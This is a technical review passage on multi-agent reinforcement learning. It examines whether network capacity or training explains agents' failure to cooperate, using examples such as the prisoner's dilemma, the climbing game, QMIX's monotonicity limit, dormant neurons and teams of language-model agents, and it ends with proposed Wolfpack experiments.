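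LOLA's results are less consistent in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, which used recurrent networks with 32 hidden units, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own color, while naive learners took coins indiscriminately. In Zhao and colleagues' version, LOLA agents soon learned to defect, whereas POLA agents cooperated. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but POLA's success shows that the networks in the second one were large enough for cooperation.

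LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *LOQA* (2024) describes a later method, COLA, that tries to remove this inconsistency.

### Each agent's data change as the others learn

When agents learn alongside each other, each agent's rewards depend on policies that are also changing. This problem, called non-stationarity, can leave both agents worse off after changes that would have helped either one alone. Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma start by cooperating at random half the time, which earns each −1.5 per round on average. If one switches to constant defection while the other stays the same, the first agent's average reward rises to −1. If both switch, each agent's reward falls to −2.

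The effect of learning on future rewards also depends on who plays whom. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained agents to maximize only their own rewards in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw only its partner's last action. With random partners, the agents quickly learned to defect. When each agent could use a separate network to choose a partner, they learned to cooperate most of the time after about 15,000 episodes, and tit-for-tat became the most common strategy.

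The change was gradual. Agents first learned to pick cooperative partners and exploit them. This gave cooperative agents more chances to play, and some agents learned to retaliate against exploiters. Defection then became less rewarding. The network that played the game had 256 hidden neurons whether agents chose their partners or were paired at random, so capacity cannot explain why agents with random partners defected.

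More information can make cooperation less likely. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) gave 32 agents small networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and let them choose partners. When the agents saw only one past move, adding the partner's identity to the input reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30% of interactions. With five or ten past moves, it stayed above 50% even when identities were visible. Son and colleagues attribute the drop to defectors using identities to single out agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. A network can ignore an extra input by giving it zero weight, so the agents could still represent every strategy they could represent without identities.

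### The climbing game

Agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests are identical. In the climbing game, which *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits to Claus and Boutilier, two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the same reward.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
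| Play B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Play C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents do best when both play A, and an agent needs almost no capacity to play A every time. But agents that start by choosing actions at random are unlikely to learn this. Against a partner that chooses each action equally often, the row agent's average rewards are −6.3 for A, −5.7 for B and 1.7 for C, and the column agent's are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore move towards C, although they earn only 5 when both play C.

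If the agents still explore a little, they can improve on this. With the column agent at C, the row agent gains 1 by switching to B. The column agent then gains 1 by also switching to B, which brings the reward to 7. They stop there because an agent that tries A alone gets −30. If the partner chooses only between A and B, A is the better reply only if the partner plays it more than 47% of the time. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this sequence and calls the problem relative overgeneralization, in which a worse equilibrium attracts learners because its actions do better on average against arbitrary partners.

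Exploration by one agent can also make the other abandon the best outcome. Suppose the row agent plays A except in a fraction ε of rounds, when it picks one of the three actions at random. The column agent earns 11 − 17.3ε on average from A and 3.7ε from C, so C is the better choice once ε exceeds about 0.52. If the column agent then switches to C, it has correctly learned the best response to its partner's current behavior, including the exploration.

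*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that a centralized critic, which estimates rewards from both agents' actions during training, does not solve the problem by itself, because each agent's policy still receives the same gradient on average. The critic can represent the high value of A and A, but the agents' separate updates do not use that value.

Changing the training tasks can help agents learn to cooperate. In *CURO* (2022), Shi and Liu found that several standard methods failed on cooperative tasks with strong relative overgeneralization. They first trained the agents on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transferred what the agents had learned to the original task. Three of the methods succeeded with this curriculum, including one based on value factorization, which combines the agents' separate value estimates.

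### Exploration among 900 agents

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Weng and Lee studied exploration in a much larger group. They placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbors. All the agents used the same network, which had one hidden layer of 96 ReLU neurons. Its input was five bits: the last actions of the agent and its four neighbors.

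A temperature setting controlled how randomly the agents acted, and it fell steadily during training. Weng and Lee varied this schedule, then measured cooperation with learning switched off and the same low temperature for every network. Cooperation, averaged over 30 seeds, fell as exploration during training increased, and it fell further when the payoffs favored defection more strongly.

Besides making the data noisier, exploration can weaken the incentive to cooperate. In Foerster and colleagues' game, a tit-for-tat partner that chose its action at random in more than 48% of rounds would no longer respond strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The threshold would differ on the grid, but neighbors' random moves weaken the link between present cooperation and future reward there too.

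A lack of hidden neurons cannot explain the decline, because five bits have only 32 possible patterns and 32 ReLU neurons are enough to assign any values to them. Weng and Lee found that the learned values of cooperating and defecting became almost equal as exploration increased. They describe the failure as "representational, not algorithmic", meaning that the networks learned poor features and the input was missing information, not that the networks were too small.

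They then added two inputs, the current temperature and a signal of how far training had progressed, and cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. The hidden layer and learning algorithm were unchanged, but the extra inputs added 192 weights, so the network's size was not strictly fixed. During the evaluation, however, the temperature was fixed and its schedule had ended. If both inputs were therefore constant, they only shifted the neurons' biases, and a five-input network with different biases could have behaved identically. The added inputs would then have helped training without being needed to represent the final policy.

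The evidence about sharing one network is weaker. Weng and Lee also split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, and report that this reduced the harm from exploration. But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee counted cooperation as collapsed when it fell below 55% for the single network but below 15% for the groups. The groups may have been less sensitive to exploration partly because they had less cooperation to lose.

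### When a defecting agent has learned successfully

So far, "failure" has meant a failure to cooperate. But most of these agents were trained to maximize their own rewards, and defection is sometimes the best way to do that. In such cases, an agent that defects has enough capacity, and its training has worked.

One can check this by fixing the other agent's policy and finding the best reply. The table shows the result for an agent that always defects in Foerster and colleagues' game, using discounted average rewards.

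| Other agent's policy | Reward from always defecting | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | −2 | −2 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | −1 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1.92 | −1 |

The defecting agent fails to maximize its reward only against tit-for-tat, so limited capacity or poor training could explain its defection only in that case. Against the other two policies, the agent already earns as much reward as it can, so a larger network or a better optimizer would not help.

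The same reasoning applies to the agents that Anastassacos and colleagues paired at random. They point out that without informed partner selection, cooperating brings no future reward, so agents prefer to defect. Changing how the agents were matched made cooperation rewarding. Zhao and colleagues do not want agents to learn unconditional cooperation, because it is usually a poor strategy for a self-interested agent.

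Two naive learners that end up defecting are harder to classify. Each has found the best reply to the other's policy, so neither has failed at its own task if that policy is held fixed. But each agent in a LOLA pair received about 0.9 more per round, so naive learning by both agents was a poor procedure even by selfish standards. One agent can also gain by switching to LOLA while the other remains a naive learner. In a separate comparison, Foerster and colleagues found that a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which received −1.54, while two naive learners received −1.99 each. Whether training failed therefore depends on whether one judges a policy against a fixed partner or a learning rule against a partner that learns.

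### When limits on size make cooperation stable

A limit on strategy size can also help agents cooperate. Suppose two agents know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, with no discounting. Both defect in the last round because no later round depends on it. Cooperating in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so both defect there too, and the same argument works back to the first round. With no limit on strategies, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

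Now suppose each agent must use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the other agent's action determines the next state. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) represents tit-for-tat with two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

The best reply to tit-for-tat over 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and then defect. This takes at least 100 states:

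1. While both agents cooperate, the machine receives the same input every round.
2. With fewer than 100 states, at least one of which defects, it has at most 98 that cooperate. After 99 cooperative rounds, it must have visited one of them twice.
3. With the same input every round, it then repeats the same cycle of cooperative states and never reaches the one that defects.

A smaller machine can defect in the last round only if it also defects earlier. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, each earlier defection gains 1 at once and loses 2 in the next round, so the machine at best breaks even. So a pair of tit-for-tat machines is in equilibrium if both agents are limited to between 2 and 99 states.

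Abraham Neyman proved a more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). According to his later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, if both machines have between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, where T is the number of rounds and k is any whole number, then for large enough T some equilibrium gives rewards within 1/k of those from full cooperation. The machines can therefore be large enough to count the rounds, but the agents must be able to choose among machines at random. If the permitted size grows exponentially with T, with a large enough exponent, the limit no longer rules out any useful strategy, and constant defection is again the only equilibrium outcome.

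Contrary to the usual inference, more capacity can make agents less cooperative, because a larger agent may be able to represent a profitable late defection that a smaller one cannot. These theorems concern which strategies are stable, not whether learning will find them.

The result also depends on limiting size rather than penalizing it. Rubinstein studied infinitely repeated play in which agents first maximize their average reward and then, among equally rewarding machines, prefer the one with the fewest states. Two tit-for-tat machines are not in equilibrium under this rule. They always cooperate, so neither uses its punishing state, and each agent can save a state by switching to a machine that always cooperates, which the other agent could then exploit by defecting.

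Rubinstein proved that full cooperation cannot be a solution in this model. Agents can do better than constant defection by taking turns exploiting each other, because this regularly uses the states that carry out punishments. In his version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 2, while taking equal turns gives an average of 1. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, showed that full cooperation can be an equilibrium even when using more memory lowers an agent's payoff, if agents can choose their machines at random.

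## What experiments on network size and cooperation show

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means choosing one action, which takes almost no capacity. Hunting with a partner or shooting at a rival takes more skill, and a larger network may be better at it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) compared two network sizes in a game of each kind. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in the hunting game and less in the shooting game.

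### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple earns 1 point and grows back after a fixed time. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits temporarily remove the other player from the game. Hits earn no points, but the shooter can collect apples alone while the other player is out. Leibo and colleagues treated frequent use of the beam as defection.

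In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues treated hunting alone as defection and measured it as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture.

To check that these games were social dilemmas, the researchers trained more and less cooperative agents, matched them against one another and tabulated the average rewards. In some versions of each game, the rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma.

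Each agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of every available action, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it. The agent acted at random in a fraction ε of steps and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value. During training, ε fell from 1 to 0.1. Each agent learned separately and treated the other as part of its environment. The input was a color image of 16 × 21 squares, and there were eight actions. By default, the network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons each, which makes 33,608 parameters if the image feeds directly into the first hidden layer.

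Agents with the larger network used the beam more in Gathering and hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the number of hidden units in the agents' networks "may be interpreted as their cognitive capacity". Aiming at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. They say the harder behavior in each game "requires a larger network size to learn".

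This wording combines two explanations. The small network may have been unable to represent the harder behavior, or able to represent it but less likely to learn it. Either would produce the observed results, and comparing two sizes under one training procedure cannot distinguish between them. Leibo and colleagues also do not report tuning the learning rate separately for each size.

Some of the evidence favors learnability. Choosing weights by hand shows that the default network is large enough for a crude form of aggression. In each player's view, the rival is red, apples are green and the player itself is blue. A neuron that subtracts a square's green and blue values from its red value responds only to the rival. Fifteen such neurons can cover the 15 squares straight ahead, and the later layers can make firing the most valuable action when any of them responds. That leaves 17 neurons in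 the first hidden layer for finding apples. This player would fire whenever its rival was in the line of fire, but it might be less effective than the larger networks, which could have learned to turn and aim.

In other experiments in the same paper, wolves in Wolfpack hunted together more when the reward for joint captures was higher. The reward affects what a network learns, but not what it has to compute to hunt with a partner, so a network that learned to hunt in a pair when the reward was high could also do so when it was low. Storing ten times as much past experience for training also reduced defection in both games, without any change to the network. If these agents had the default network, 32 neurons per layer are enough for at least some cooperative hunting, though not necessarily enough to match the larger network.

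The larger network's defection in Gathering may also show that the agent learned well, since removing a rival can raise the agent's reward. Better learning could therefore reduce cooperation in that game.

### A limit that extra neurons cannot remove

QMIX, a popular method for training cooperative teams, has a provable limit on what it can represent. The agents share one reward, and each has a network that estimates the values of its own actions, Qᵢ, from what it has observed. During training, a mixing network combines these into an estimate of the whole team's value, Q_tot. The mixing network's weights cannot be negative, so raising any agent's Qᵢ never lowers Q_tot. After training, the agents can therefore maximize Q_tot by each taking the action with its highest Qᵢ. With ten agents and ten actions each, this means comparing 100 values instead of 10 billion.

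The cost is that QMIX cannot represent some payoffs. *QPLEX* uses this two-agent game, in which both agents receive the same reward:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Play B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Play C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If the other agent plays A, A is better than B for the first agent, which requires Q₁(A) > Q₁(B). If the other agent plays B, B is better, which requires Q₁(B) > Q₁(A). No mixing network with non-negative weights can meet both conditions, however wide it is. Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) call payoffs like these non-monotonic in *MAVEN*.

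A method that cannot represent the payoffs may still learn the best policy. In this game, the agents only need to give A their highest value. Whether they do so under QMIX depends on how it fits the payoffs it cannot represent exactly.

Suppose the training data contain all nine outcomes equally often. If both agents prefer A, the best fit that QMIX can represent gives 8 to the outcome in which both play A and −6, the average of four −12s and four 0s, to each of the others. The total squared error is 8 × 6² = 288. If both agents rank A last, the best fit gives −8 to each of the five outcomes that involve A and 0 to the rest, for a total squared error of 16² + 4 × 4² = 320.

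According to *QPLEX* (2020), which introduced a rival method of the same name, QMIX learned a value of −8 for A and chose the wrong action. It had therefore settled on the worse of these two fits. A mixing network with one ReLU neuron can represent the better one. If each Qᵢ is 1 for A and 0 for the other actions, the network only has to compute

Q_tot = 14·max(0, Q₁ + Q₂ − 1) − 6.

QMIX's limit is real, but it did not force the wrong choice in this game. The failure was one of training.

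*QPLEX* also describes a harder game, in which the agents receive 6 instead of 0 if both play B or both play C. The best fit in which both agents rank A first has a total error of 486, compared with 344 for the best fit in which both rank it last, so even a perfect optimizer would choose the wrong action from evenly spread data. The agents' own networks can still represent the policy of always playing A, but the mixing network's limit affects them because their training depends on its estimates.

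Changing the rewards can remove the problem. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) used a similar game with a highest reward of 12 and replaced each −12 with −0.5. QMIX then chose A, although it still could not represent the payoffs exactly and assigned a value of −0.3 to every outcome except the best.

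### Why QMIX can still win on benchmarks

Several alternatives to QMIX loosen or remove its restriction on how the agents' values combine, and the papers that introduced them reported better results than QMIX's. Hu, Harding and colleagues suspected that differences in implementation explained much of the improvement. They tuned the same kinds of settings for each method, such as the optimizer and the amount of exploration. They also brought the networks closer in size, which meant shrinking QPLEX's mixing network from 476,000 parameters to 152,000, compared with 41,000 for QMIX's.

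Most of the tests came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle. The table gives average scores over nine hard battles and a game in which agents hunt prey.

| Method | Restriction on combining values | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | Simple sum | 91.2% |
| QMIX | Monotonic | 94.9% |
| QPLEX | Weaker than QMIX's | 92.5% |
| WQMIX | Weaker than QPLEX's | 90.5% |
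| LICA | None | 29.2% |

The first four scores are close, and each comes from only about five runs per task, so their ranking is uncertain. LICA also differs from the others in how it learns its policies. But if QMIX's restriction seriously hurt its performance on these tasks, VDN should have done much worse, since it can represent even less.

This is compatible with QMIX's failure on the matrix games. Hu, Harding and colleagues argue that SMAC does not require non-monotonic values, because its rewards come mostly from damage to the enemy, which can be divided among the agents. When QMIX can represent a good solution, its restriction rules out only combinations that the task does not need, so there is less to search during training.

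They tested this idea more directly with two other methods, which do not need the restriction to choose actions. Removing the restriction enlarged the function class without adding parameters, the reverse of what redundant linear layers do, and the larger class made both methods learn less efficiently.

Their results also include a clear example of poor training that looks like a lack of capacity. On a battle called *corridor*, QMIX originally won 0% of the time, but it won 100% with a different optimizer and other tuned settings. They report no change in network size for this battle. On another battle, widening the network from 64 to 256 units raised the win rate by 18 percentage points, while exploring for longer raised it by 23.

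Mahajan and colleagues argue, however, that on some non-monotonic games, more exploration makes QMIX less likely to learn the best action in a fixed time, because it cannot retain that action's true value. Their method gives all agents a shared random signal at the start of each episode, so that they explore together. Each signal selects a different monotonic estimate of the team's value. On a ten-step game, this method reached the best possible total of 13, while QMIX stayed at 10.

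*QPLEX* compared QPLEX with a "Large QMIX" that had about as many parameters, and QPLEX still won clearly on StarCraft. Extra parameters alone therefore do not explain QPLEX's advantage in that experiment. The result does not prove that QMIX lacked the capacity for those battles, since better tuning later brought a much smaller QMIX to a similar level. *QPLEX* also reports that adding a layer to QPLEX's attention module slightly slowed learning on StarCraft, although a larger module had helped on the harder matrix game.

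More recent experiments favor removing the restriction. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave QMIX an unrestricted mixing network, and it learned the correct payoffs in two matrix games that ordinary QMIX got wrong. But agents can still choose badly when they follow their own rankings, because an unrestricted network can compute the correct team value even if an agent ranks the best action last. Hu, Cui and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that such solutions are unstable when agents mostly take the actions they currently prefer. If the agents always explore at random, nothing favors the good solutions over the bad ones.

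The unrestricted version also beat QMIX on three StarCraft battles and three football tasks. It also used different learning targets and an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations, so its success may depend on the combination. This could explain the apparent conflict with the 2021 results. Whether extra capacity helps these teams seems to depend on how they explore and learn.

### Neurons that stop contributing

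Larger networks may also help less than expected because many of their neurons become dormant, with outputs close to zero. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) described this in agents that learn alone, in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Qin, Ma and colleagues (2024) found it in teams trained with QMIX and similar methods, in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Value Factorization*. The dormant neurons were mainly in the mixing network, and their share rose with the number of agents across three StarCraft tasks with 3, 10 and 27 agents.

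Qin and colleagues also found a few neurons with unusually large outputs. Their method, ReBorn, periodically shares each of these neurons' weights with several dormant ones, without changing the agents' preferences between actions. It improved the results of QMIX, QPLEX and another method without adding neurons, so the original networks were already large enough for the better results.

Qin and colleagues describe the problem as a loss of "expressive power". In a small test, they fitted a four-neuron mixing network to a simple function, and the error rose as they made more neurons dormant. This shows that a network fits less well with fewer working neurons, but it doesn't show that the architecture has lost capacity.

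A team can also become worse at learning a task it has already mastered. In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a series of tasks and then returned them to the first one. Agents using QMIX and QPLEX did not regain their earlier performance, even with ample training, and did much worse than newly initialized networks of the same design. Network size cannot explain the decline, because the same design had succeeded on the task before.

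Liu, Gao and colleagues traced the problem to neurons whose gradients are very small compared with their weights. Their method replaces each such neuron with three: a frozen copy, a new trainable neuron, and a frozen neuron that initially cancels the new one's output. This helped the agents adapt, but it adds parameters and enlarges the function class, at least until the method prunes the frozen neurons. Its benefits are therefore weaker evidence than ReBorn's about the capacity of a network of the original size.

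The effect also appears in networks as small as Leibo and colleagues' default. In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated drones to provide emergency communications to users whose needs changed. The drones shared networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and 40–45% of these neurons were dormant. Resetting selected neurons during training cut the dormant share to 10–20% and raised the average return by 24.9% without changing the architecture.

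Qiu and colleagues reset a neuron only if both its output and its gradient were small. In one layer, about 45% of neurons had small outputs, but only about 17% had small gradients. Many of the neurons with small outputs were still changing, so a count of dormant neurons can exaggerate how much of a network has stopped learning. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) add that such counts are less informative for complex architectures, in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*.

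None of this shows that Leibo and colleagues' small networks had dormant neurons. But if they did, resetting those neurons might have changed behavior in some of the same ways as enlarging the networks did.

### Teams of language-model agents

Researchers can use teams of language-model agents to study cooperation without training. They can keep the model's weights fixed and change only the number of agents, what each one sees and how they communicate. If the same model does well in one arrangement and badly in another, the size of its network cannot explain the difference.

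*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared teams with a single agent on tasks where no solution could satisfy both a safety goal and a business goal. A team could balance the two goals differently from a single agent using the same model. Much of the safety gap came from diffusion of responsibility, as each agent kept to its own part of the work and none looked after the safety of the whole. Appointing one agent as safety lead and having a coordinator write a safety specification most reliably restored the single agent's behavior. Both changes alter the model's instructions without making the model larger.

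*Worse Together* (2026) studied groups of users who drew on a shared resource, such as a limited supply of time or money. Either a single agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent, with or without communication between the agents. The researchers chose requests that current models could handle individually, so that failures would reflect poor coordination rather than a lack of skill. Groups did worse when each user had a separate agent.

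The arrangements in *Worse Together* also differ in what each agent knows, since an agent that serves everyone knows all the requests, while a separate agent at first knows only its own user's. The models and reasoning settings also varied across the four environments, so a difference between two environments could reflect the models as well as the tasks.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes closest to changing the grouping alone. Nine agents had to share out eight jobs, and each agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition, all the agents in a group received the same number, and in the other they received different ones. Each condition had 24 groups and used exactly the same set of prompts overall, so the conditions differed only in how the researchers assigned the prompts to groups.

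| Model | Condition | Average jobs completed | Groups that completed all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Same number within a group | 5.12 | 0 of 24 |
| Sol | Different numbers | 7.25 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemini | Same number within a group | 5.50 | 1 of 24 |
| Gemini | Different numbers | 7.25 | 13 of 24 |

The agents' choices hardly changed overall. With Sol, for example, 160 of 216 requests went to option A when numbers were the same within groups, and 158 did when they were different. A likely explanation is that agents with identical prompts tend to make the same choice, while the job requires them to spread out. Another model, Haiku, chose A in every condition, so different numbers did not help it.

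These results show that a group of language model agents can fail even when their underlying model can make the choices needed to succeed. Model size may still affect cooperation, since a larger model might coordinate well even when every agent receives the same prompt.

### An experiment for Wolfpack

Further experiments could determine why Leibo and colleagues' smaller networks hunted alone more often. They would use a version of Wolfpack in which large networks usually cooperate and small ones usually do not, and test whether small networks can represent cooperative hunting and whether they can learn it through training.

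The researchers should tune each network size separately, with the same number of trials for the learning rate, the amount of stored experience and the exploration schedule. They would then train about 30 new pairs at each size. If no small pair cooperated in 30 runs, the true success rate for small pairs would probably be below 10%. If the difference between the sizes disappeared, that would mean the original settings had put the small networks at a disadvantage, and there would no longer be a case for a capacity limit.

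Experiments should also include pairs with one large and one small network. If a small network cooperates with a large partner but not with another small one, it has enough capacity for its own part, and the difficulty would lie in how two small networks learn together.

One way to test whether cooperation earns a wolf more reward would be to fix one wolf's policy and train the other to maximize its own reward. If hunting alone is the best response to a cooperative partner, small networks that hunt alone have not failed at their own task. The question would then be why larger networks cooperate when hunting alone would earn them more.

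The easiest way to test capacity is to train small networks with a higher reward for joint captures, then place them in the original version of the task with learning switched off. If they hunt together as often as the large networks do, small networks have enough capacity for that level of cooperation. If they don't, they may have learned a poor strategy, so the next step would be to give them a better one to copy.

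In a distillation experiment, a small network would learn to copy a large cooperative one. Its training data should include situations that arise when the small network plays, because its mistakes may lead to positions that the large network never reaches. The researchers should try copying the large network's choice of action and, separately, its estimated values for all eight actions.

The two versions test different things. If the small network can copy the choices, it has the capacity for the cooperative policy. But a deep Q-network learns through its value estimates, so if it cannot represent the values well enough, it may fail to learn a policy that it can represent. QMIX has this problem in the harder matrix game. If distillation fails in both versions, a capacity limit becomes more likely. As a control, the researchers should distil a cooperative small network into another small one.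 If that fails too, the distillation method is probably at fault.

One experiment would resume ordinary training with two small networks that have learned through distillation to cooperate. Their stored experience should come from their own cooperative play, and ε should stay at 0.1. Restarting it at 1 would make both wolves act at random and could destroy the cooperation before they could maintain it.

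If the wolves continue to hunt together, cooperation is stable under the original procedure, and the small networks only had trouble reaching it. If they stop, their rewards against a fixed cooperative partner would help explain why. A rise in reward would mean that hunting alone earns more, while a fall would suggest a training problem, such as too high a learning rate or inaccurate value estimates. The researchers should also restart two large networks in the same way, because the restart itself might disrupt cooperation at any size.

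The researchers could add a redundant linear layer next to each of the network's three weight matrices, with no activation function in between. The network has 32 neurons per layer, so each added matrix would be 32 × 32. The added matrices would start as the identity, so the network would initially behave as before. They would add 3,072 weights, about 9% of the default network's parameters, and the researchers could merge them into the original matrices after training.

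If these networks learned to cooperate from random weights and the ordinary small ones did not, the original size was sufficient and the extra parameters made training easier. If these networks failed to learn it, extra neurons might still help training in ways that redundant layers cannot.
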